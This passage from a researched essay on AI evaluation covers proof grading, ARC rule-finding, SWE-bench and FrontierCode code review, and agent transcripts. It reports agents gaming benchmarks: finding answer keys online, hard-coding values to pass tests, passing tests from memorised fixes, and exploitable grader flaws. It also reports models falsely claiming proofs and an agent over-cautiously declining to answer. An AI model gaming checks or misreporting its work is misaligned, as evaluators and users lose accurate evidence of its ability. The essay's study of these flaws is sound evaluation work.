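| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |

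The best proof score had risen from 30% to 98% in a year. Final-answer scores no longer overstated the strongest models' ability to write proofs, but they were still a poor guide to the differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on answers but about 21 points behind it on proofs. With only six problems, small differences in proof scores mean little, but this gap is larger than one problem is worth.

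Automatic grading of proofs had improved too. Three models graded each solution, discussed it if their scores differed much, and gave it the lowest of their scores. People then reviewed the results and changed few of them. The individual graders varied, however. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs scored 47.0% after human review. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. People also had to revise the marking schemes a lot, because small wording problems misled the graders.

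### What a Lean check establishes

By late 2026, AI systems were solving open research problems, and many of their proofs came with computer-checkable versions. Research proofs are harder to grade than olympiad answers because there may be no reference solution and few people may know the field. In First Proof, a set of research questions, the mathematicians who wrote the questions grade the answers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics generally, which arises because no researcher can personally check every result.

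Lean is a programming language in which people can write both mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Subramanian (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Lean* that the kernel is the only part users have to trust. It checks a proof the same way whether the proof comes from a careful mathematician or from a model that often makes mistakes. De Moura (2026), the language's creator, says in a talk titled *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it independently.

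A successful check leaves almost no doubt that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to decide whether that statement is the one people care about. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and writes in Lean that, for every n, there are primes p and q above n that differ by at most two. In this version p and q can be the same prime, so the statement only requires that there be infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would accept a short proof of it. People also have to check the definitions and any added assumptions, and judge whether the result is new or important.

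Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists a system called AxiomProver that solved 8 of the 12 Putnam problems with Lean proofs during the competition. In a research example given by De Moura, the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000, and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. Lean's check confirms the theorem but does not show how much of the work ChatGPT did.

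Dekoninck and colleagues use Lean to grade proofs in ArXivLean, a benchmark built from new research papers. A person experienced in Lean first compares each formal statement with the claim in the paper. The model then receives the result in both ordinary language and Lean and must supply the proof. A separate program checks that the model has not changed the meaning of the statement. They also run ArXivMath, in which models give final answers to research questions, and BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove false claims.

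| Model, September 2026 editions | ArXivMath (answers) | BrokenArXiv (false claims) | ArXivLean (proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 63.5% | 17.0% |

The columns use different questions, so a lower percentage in one does not by itself show a weaker ability. The order of the models is more informative. On Lean proofs, the top three models rank in the reverse of their order on final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 did best on Lean proofs because it is better at programming. If so, ArXivLean partly measures skill with Lean, and a model that fails may still have a sound proof in ordinary language. Petrov and colleagues point out that a small coding error can make an otherwise valid argument fail.

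Lean also limits which problems the benchmark can include. The reviewers keep only results with concise statements and proofs that a model could reasonably be expected to formalise. Without that selection, models score close to zero. A Lean benchmark can therefore have almost no false positives on its formal statements and still provide little evidence about models' ability in mathematics that is hard to write in Lean.

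BrokenArXiv avoids the need to check proofs in a different way, by asking models to prove false statements. Any proof they offer must be wrong, so the grader only has to recognise whether a reply claims to have one. A reply earns full marks for identifying the statement as false and two-thirds for admitting that it has no proof, so a model that always gave up would score 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that, although it answered 87.7% of the ArXivMath questions correctly. Its accuracy on final answers was a poor guide to whether anyone could trust its proofs.

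### Grid puzzles that ask for the rule

François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each task shows several coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The grader compares the result with the correct grid, and the solver does not have to state the rule.

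In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for both their final answers and the reasoning behind them. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are similar to those in the ARC benchmark but simpler. Each puzzle focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They gave each model the puzzles in two versions, one as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colours, and one as images. In the main comparison, the models could use Python and a medium amount of reasoning.

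The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups. Intended rules matched the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules did not fit them. In one puzzle, the task is to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right output, but it did not involve the middle position.

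Classifying the rules is partly subjective. One researcher classified each rule, another reviewed the classification, and the team discussed doubtful cases. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, they agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

In the text version, o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people had managed in an earlier study. However, 20.9% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended rule and another 6.3% with an incorrect one. About 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, or 9% excluding the many human rules that were too unclear to classify. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they were given digits as labels for the colours, and several of their unintended rules relied on the order of those digits. People had seen coloured images, so they could not have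 made this mistake.

The study's breakdown also makes it possible to calculate how often each model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right.

| Model and version | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, visual | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual | 5.8% | 23.5% |
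| Claude Sonnet 4, visual | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text puzzles, grid accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, while on image puzzles it understated this. Claude's grid accuracy on text was about the same as the rate at which it found the intended rule, but only because some correct grids that came from other rules were offset by the many puzzles where it stated the intended rule and got the grid wrong. o3's grid accuracy on text was about 21 points higher than Claude's, but the two models found the intended rule equally often.

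In the visual version, when o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was still wrong 49% of the time, by the same calculation. The figure was 72% for Claude and 81% for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or matched a colour to the wrong digit. Using Python raised o3's visual accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software. If only the grids had been scored, these mistakes in seeing and drawing would have counted as failures to find the rule.

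The size of the required grid may also matter. Counting puzzles often need only a short row of cells, and o3 scored 80% on them in text, compared with 61% for people. Puzzles about cleaning up a picture require copying almost the whole grid, and o3 scored 46.7% on them, compared with 89% for people. Beger and colleagues think this suggests that models have trouble producing complex grids. But the models also relied on unintended rules unusually often in the clean-up puzzles, so copying errors are probably not the whole explanation.

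### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

These findings depend on the rules that the models reported, and a model's account of its own reasoning is not always accurate. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule would produce the grid that came with it. It did in more than 90% of cases for every model and version, including wrong grids, so it is unlikely that the models attached plausible rules to unrelated grids. But the check can't show which rule a model used to produce a correct grid, because an intended and an unintended rule often give the same result. A model could have used either one and reported the other.

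Changing the puzzle is a better test because it does not depend on trusting the model's explanation. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", changing only the labels in each puzzle. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public ARC evaluation set fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The drop supports the idea that models exploit the digits, although unfamiliar symbols might also make a grid harder to read.

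An evaluator can also test one rule on many grids, because a rule that works by coincidence is unlikely to get them all right. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. But a single slip fails the whole puzzle, as with the move-by-move puzzle grader.

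*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) instead tested several uses of the same rule. After seeing the examples, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. Software could grade all five tasks. Five newer models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary ARC puzzles, but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of them.

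Some of that fall is inevitable when a model has to pass five tests instead of one. For 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had initially passed in full, the researchers compared five different tests with one test repeated five times. The varied tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeated test in 20.2%, so most of the failures came from unreliability that repetition alone would have exposed. Still, the varied tests changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on ordinary puzzles, 63.4%, but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which had scored 72.9%.

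*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradicted rules they had already written correctly as programs. Each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again. It may have found a different one, so a contradiction doesn't necessarily mean that the model misreported its reasoning. In the earlier ConceptARC study, too, a model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only about 55% of the puzzles checked. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how often models find the intended idea, but weak evidence of how a model solved a particular puzzle.

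### When a correct answer is enough

One objection is that users want the right answer and don't care how the model found it. This is persuasive when the user can easily check the answer. If a model factors a large number, the user can multiply the factors to check the result, so it doesn't matter whether the model guessed. Beger and colleagues also accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences that people have missed.

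The argument is weaker when the user will apply the same method to new cases. In one ConceptARC puzzle, which asks for the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the area around it. This worked for the examples and would have worked for all the test grids, but it would have failed on a stack with a sparse shape on top. In such cases, an accurate test score is a misleading guide to how the method will perform on new cases.

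Final-answer accuracy is also an inadequate measure when the user cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the 2025 olympiad study, the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whether or not they had. Newer models can be much better at reporting when they have not found a proof. On the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 replies. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not find a proof in the other 91. On ArXivMath, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Answers from such a model are much more useful to a mathematician than answers from one that presents every guess as a proof, even if the two models are equally accurate.

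## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Most coding benchmarks grade a program by running it. This is a more demanding check than comparing two numbers, because a lucky guess will rarely give the right result on every input the tests try. But other people also have to read software and modify it later. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, often reject code that works.

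### How an issue becomes a pass or a fail

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Developers had already resolved the issue through a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that included unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of behaviour.

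OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench grades an agent's code. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the human fix, and edits the files without seeing the tests. A program then runs two sets of tests on the edited code. Tests in the first set failed before the fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

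In the original version of the benchmark, this procedure often failed good solutions. One task was based on a report that scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignored a setting named "copy". To pass the tests, a solution had to warn that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each one, and discarded the 68.3% in which any of the three reported a serious problem. The most common complaint, made about 61.1% of the 1,699 tasks, was that the tests might reject valid solutions.

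OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new version, SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so a shift towards easier tasks cannot explain the whole increase.

Even well-chosen tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A patch (a set of edits to the code) can pass them and still fail on other inputs. It can also duplicate code elsewhere in the project, ignore the project's conventions or leave out documentation, and none of this affects the score.

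### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, examined how much these omissions matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, leaving out runs in which it had found the human solution online. None was ready to be merged into the project's code.

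Only four of the 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing pull request, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the maintainers had taken to do the original work. These rough estimates suggest that the agent had done a good part of the job but had not finished it. However, four passing pull requests are too few to give a reliable rate, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

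### Maintainers review 296 pull requests

METR published a larger study in March 2026 with actual maintainers as reviewers. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) and 47 of the original human patches. METR told them that people had written some patches, but not which ones.

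The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR made the review easier on the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the fault that every passing submission in the first study had shared.

The human patches serve as a baseline, because people disagree about code and even a good patch may meet a strict reviewer. The projects had accepted all 47 in real life, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them this time. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement seems to have concerned final details. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

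adjusted rate = acceptance rate for the model / acceptance rate for human patches

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68 = 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The earlier formula for grader error applies here, with the maintainers as the grader and f = 0.68. Dividing by 0.68 is correct only if they never accept a bad patch (g = 0). If they also accepted 10% of the bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 41% of the patches were good, and the adjusted rate of 50% would be too high. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, which are already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted rates are too low.

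After the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

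METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this hardly changed the results. However, the check was small, and METR had not chosen the patches at random. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 19%.

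### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or did not resolve the issue, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. The first two kinds are clear failures that the tests missed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved that quality. Judged by the tests alone, GPT-5 was almost equal to Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with 61 passing patches to their 60 and 63, but its code quality was substantially worse.

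METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were again about half of their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details cannot explain most of the gap.

### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates, widening the gap by an estimated 9.6 points a year. The standard error was 5.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 20. The estimate depends on which models and projects it includes.

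| Patches included | Gap (points) | Change in gap per year (points) | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | +9.6 | 5.5 |
| Leading models only | 20.6 | +4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |

The second row leaves out GPT-5, which did not have the best test score when it came out. Without it, the estimated trend falls by more than half and is far from statistically significant. GPT-5, a late model with poor code quality, may therefore account for much of the apparent trend. In scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers, the estimated trend runs in the opposite direction. METR treats the trend as weak evidence, which seems right for five models released over little more than a year. The gap itself appears in all three projects. Its size varies a good deal, but Sphinx and pytest had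 only one reviewer each, so differences between projects can't be separated from differences between reviewers.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and the study used their finished patches. METR expects that better prompts and agent software would solve many of the quality problems. The study also covered only one benchmark and one kind of agent software, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now well behind the best. The results are mainly a warning against reading a score of 60% as the ability to resolve 60% of real issues unaided.

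### Whether style is part of coding ability

People who consider style part of coding ability can argue that merged code may stay in a project for years, and that others have to understand it before they can change it safely. Duplicated functions and missing documentation slow later changes. A developer who regularly leaves colleagues to fix these problems is less capable in a way an employer would notice, even if the code runs.

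However, many standards vary by project. The projects in METR's first study were large and had hundreds of contributors, and METR notes that a lot of software has much lower requirements. Standards are also partly personal, as the maintainers showed when they rejected almost a third of the human patches. Standards may change too. METR says formatting and documentation might matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance, since they can remember more and type faster than people, but it considers this somewhat unlikely.

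Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim specifies which ability the model has. A model that ignores a project's naming conventions may still be able to repair a reported bug. For that ability, the conventions are an auxiliary demand, like the instruction to answer 1 or 2 in Hu and Frank's grammar test. But following them is part of the ability to contribute to an established project without supervision. SWE-bench Verified is much better evidence of the first ability than of the second, even though its tasks come from real projects. It is imperfect evidence even of the first, since the maintainers found bugs in patches that had passed the tests.

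### Tests that reject working code

Tests can also reject code that correctly resolves the issue. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the reviews found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

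In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a valid solution need not have. The tests for one task, from the Python error checker pylint, imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. If an agent solved the problem but gave its function another name, the tests crashed before checking anything.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description did not request, a flaw OpenAI calls "too wide". For example, a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one solution that a function failed to find. The tests came from a pull request that had fixed three issues, so models often fixed the one described and failed the tests for the other two.

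About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time. As the formula for grader error implies, flaws that mattered little when models solved a third of the tasks can keep the benchmark from measuring most of the remaining progress when models solve four-fifths.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A model that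 has memorized the original fix can pass an overly narrow test that a better programmer would fail, so the score partly measures memory.

These findings can be consistent with METR's check, in which the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue in 27. The OpenAI reviewers looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, and asked whether a task's tests could reject a valid solution. METR asked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong, so the share of tasks with unfair tests can be much higher than the share of failed patches that deserved to pass. All three examples above also come from projects outside METR's sample.

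OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended using the newer SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks were available. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### FrontierCode's criteria

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to reduce both kinds of error by having maintainers write the grading criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for the projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent must work out the rest from the code and the project's general guidelines.

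Each task has two kinds of criteria. Blockers are criteria that a solution must meet before the maintainer would merge it, such as correct behaviour, adequate speed and leaving unrelated files unchanged. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability, which affect the score but would not prevent a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. For example, a solution that fails only a readability criterion worth 10% of the total scores 90%. If it also changed an unrelated file, and the maintainer had made that a blocker, it would score 0%.

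Several of the checks address problems found in SWE-bench Verified. When a valid solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which would have helped with "get_annotation". The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code to check that they fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the bug. To assess code quality, a language model compares the patch with a written description of what the maintainer wants.

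Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass, then writes a valid but unusual one to check that the criteria accept it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-bench Pro, though they apply this figure to false positives alone in one place and to both false positives and false negatives in another.

Scores on the 100 hardest tasks were low at first. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3%. Later models did much better on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder edition.

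| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

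The new tasks require larger changes and have 43% more blockers. Many of the added criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the description mentions only one place. The new edition separates the models much more clearly, but the scoring rule may exaggerate the differences. Suppose a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently. It will meet all ten blockers in 60% of attempts, but all 14 in only 49%. A second model that meets each blocker 90% of the time will meet all ten in 35% of attempts and all 14 in 23%. Going from ten blockers to 14 lowers the second model's pass rate from 58% of the first's to 47%, although neither model has changed. As with the thousand-move puzzles, a low score can come from one mistake among many correct decisions.

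### Whose standards the scores reflect

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are subjective, because a maintainer has to decide which to include, how much weight to give each one and whether it should be a blocker. One task asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. A user would see the same text, but the solution failed a blocker and scored zero. The maintainer had a sound reason for the blocker. If someone later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. Another maintainer might have asked for a small correction and still given credit for the rest.

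FrontierCode also tests requirements that the task description leaves out, which OpenAI counted as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified. Testing an unstated requirement can still be fair if a competent newcomer could discover it. A careful programmer could search for other copies of a bug, for example, but nobody could work out from the pylint issue that a function had to be called "get_annotation". Whether all of FrontierCode's hidden criteria meet this standard depends on how well the maintainers and Cognition's reviewers judged what an outsider could infer.

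Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's results. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's coding model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests tasks with very detailed instructions, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Cognition's benchmark may therefore suit its own model, although SWE-2 also beat Fable 5.1 on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. SWE-2 also fell from third to sixth of the eight models in the table when Cognition released the harder edition of FrontierCode, a result the company would be unlikely to publish if it wanted only to flatter its product.

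The scores also depend on the software that runs each model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists several such programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect the software. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the first edition, adds that the benchmark measures what one group of maintainers would merge into their own projects, and that subjective criteria especially need outside review. Other maintainers of the same projects could review the patches without seeing the criteria, to show how often they agree with the scores. Cognition would have to give them access, because it keeps the tasks private so that future models can't train on them.

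## Action logs and reasoning traces as evidence of ability

Many agent tasks don't produce code that a maintainer could review. When an agent changes a flight booking, for example, the result is an altered database, and the easiest way to grade the run is to compare that database with the one the task should produce. Each run also produces a transcript, the full log of the agent's actions, tool results and messages. The transcript may include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Transcripts take far more effort to grade than a final state, but they can help an evaluator work out whether a pass came from the ability being tested and what caused a failure.

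### Tasks whose correct result is no change

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design, and an agent that did nothing passed them because the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent can get that result by looking up the ticket, reading the rules and refusing, but also by misunderstanding the request or crashing before it does anything. The same weakness affects 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks.

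These tasks also make ordinary scores hard to interpret. The GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks, but all, some or none of those passes could have been on impossible tasks, so its success rate on the other 62% of tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 56%. Separate scores for the two groups would remove this uncertainty.

For 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader checks whether the agent's reply contains particular text from the database, so an agent can pass by pasting in the entire database. According to Zhu and colleagues, the two flaws together affect 40% of the airline tasks.

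The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three rules for tests that compare the state an agent leaves with a stored answer. The stored answer should include every state that a successful agent could produce, so that correct work doesn't fail. The comparison should also cover parts of the state that the agent had no reason to change, because the test would otherwise miss damage there. Finally, the target state should be complex enough that a trivial action cannot reach it. A task whose correct outcome is no change can't meet the third rule, so the grader needs other evidence, such as a log entry showing that the agent looked up the relevant ticket before refusing the request.

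### Estimated errors in both directions

The rest of the checklist covers task design, other grading methods and the reporting of results. All ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had shortcomings in reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design. The researchers estimated how much several flaws could change a score. They also revised CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that was still in development.

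| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 too high |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing or pasting in the database can pass | Up to 40 too high |
| CVE-Bench (website attacks) | A command counts even if it never runs | 32.5 too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The test inputs vary too little | About 31 too high |
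| WebArena (website tasks) | Irrelevant text and empty replies can pass | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after release | 28 too low |

The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures measure how much an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, so published scores were not necessarily wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are stronger evidence of actual error because they come from re-examining the work of real systems.

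CVE-Bench shows the risk of reading logs too mechanically. In one kind of attack, the attacker extracts information by making a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right. The database's log held more information than the final state, but the grader only searched it for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could therefore pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it.

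### Shortcuts in successful runs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined transcripts on a much larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. They then had GPT-5 search 1,634 transcripts for behaviours they had described in written criteria. These transcripts came from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results).

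Some agents passed benchmark tasks without doing the work. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the answer key online, either in a copy of the benchmark's dataset or in a research paper. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests.

Unsupported answers were much more common than stolen ones. GPT-5 flagged 44.7% of the successful AssistantBench runs because the agent had not fully checked its answer. In one run, the agent found the closest bar and stated that it had wheelchair access without consulting any source. Such an answer may come from memory or a lucky guess, so even though it is correct, it is poor evidence that the agent can do the research the task was meant to test.

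Transcripts can also show that a whole set of results is invalid. The official τ-bench code includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before they discovered from the logs that some of the examples were questions from the test itself, which the accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. They discarded all of the agent's results.

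### Broken environments and refusals in failed runs

Many failures had causes outside the model. The criteria for an environmental barrier covered problems such as a crashing browser, a missing software package or a search tool that had reached its usage limit.

| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
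| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |

A working environment would not necessarily have turned 40% of failures into successes. On AssistantBench, the criterion applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, so successful runs could hardly meet it. On SciCode, a run counted as successful if the agent solved any part of the task, and many agents succeeded despite a barrier.

The CORE-Bench figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. The study's other results imply that agents succeeded in about 28% of those runs. Combined with the table, this implies a success rate of about 37% for runs without a barrier. If barriers occurred at random, they lowered the overall score by about 9 points. The true effect may be smaller, because difficult tasks probably need more software and so are more likely to hit a barrier. Kapoor and colleagues note that measuring the effect properly would require fixing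 the problem in each run and restarting from the point of failure, which they could not afford.

Instructions caused other failures. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it was not sure the information was sufficient. When agents could not find an answer, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank, but the instructions in the software running them were to return text and mark the attempt unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

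Not every error in a log affects the outcome. On SciCode, at least one tool call failed in 97.7% of the unsuccessful runs and in all of the successful ones. Someone who read only the transcripts of unsuccessful runs would miss this comparison and might blame the tools.

Refusals can completely hide an ability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards in place, the reasoning version of GPT-5 refused every prompt in the agent tests and the long written tests. SecureBio also tested a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to comply with such requests. This model scored 97.5% on one agent task and 57.9% on a harder version of that task. If SecureBio had counted the refusals as failures, the score would have been zero and would have measured the safeguards rather than the model's knowledge.

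However, the helpful-only version is an imperfect substitute for the standard one. On a set of shorter questions about human pathogens, where refusals were rare or absent, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the standard version scored 53.7%. The extra training may have reduced its ability, so its results could still be too low.

### How to score a run that cheated

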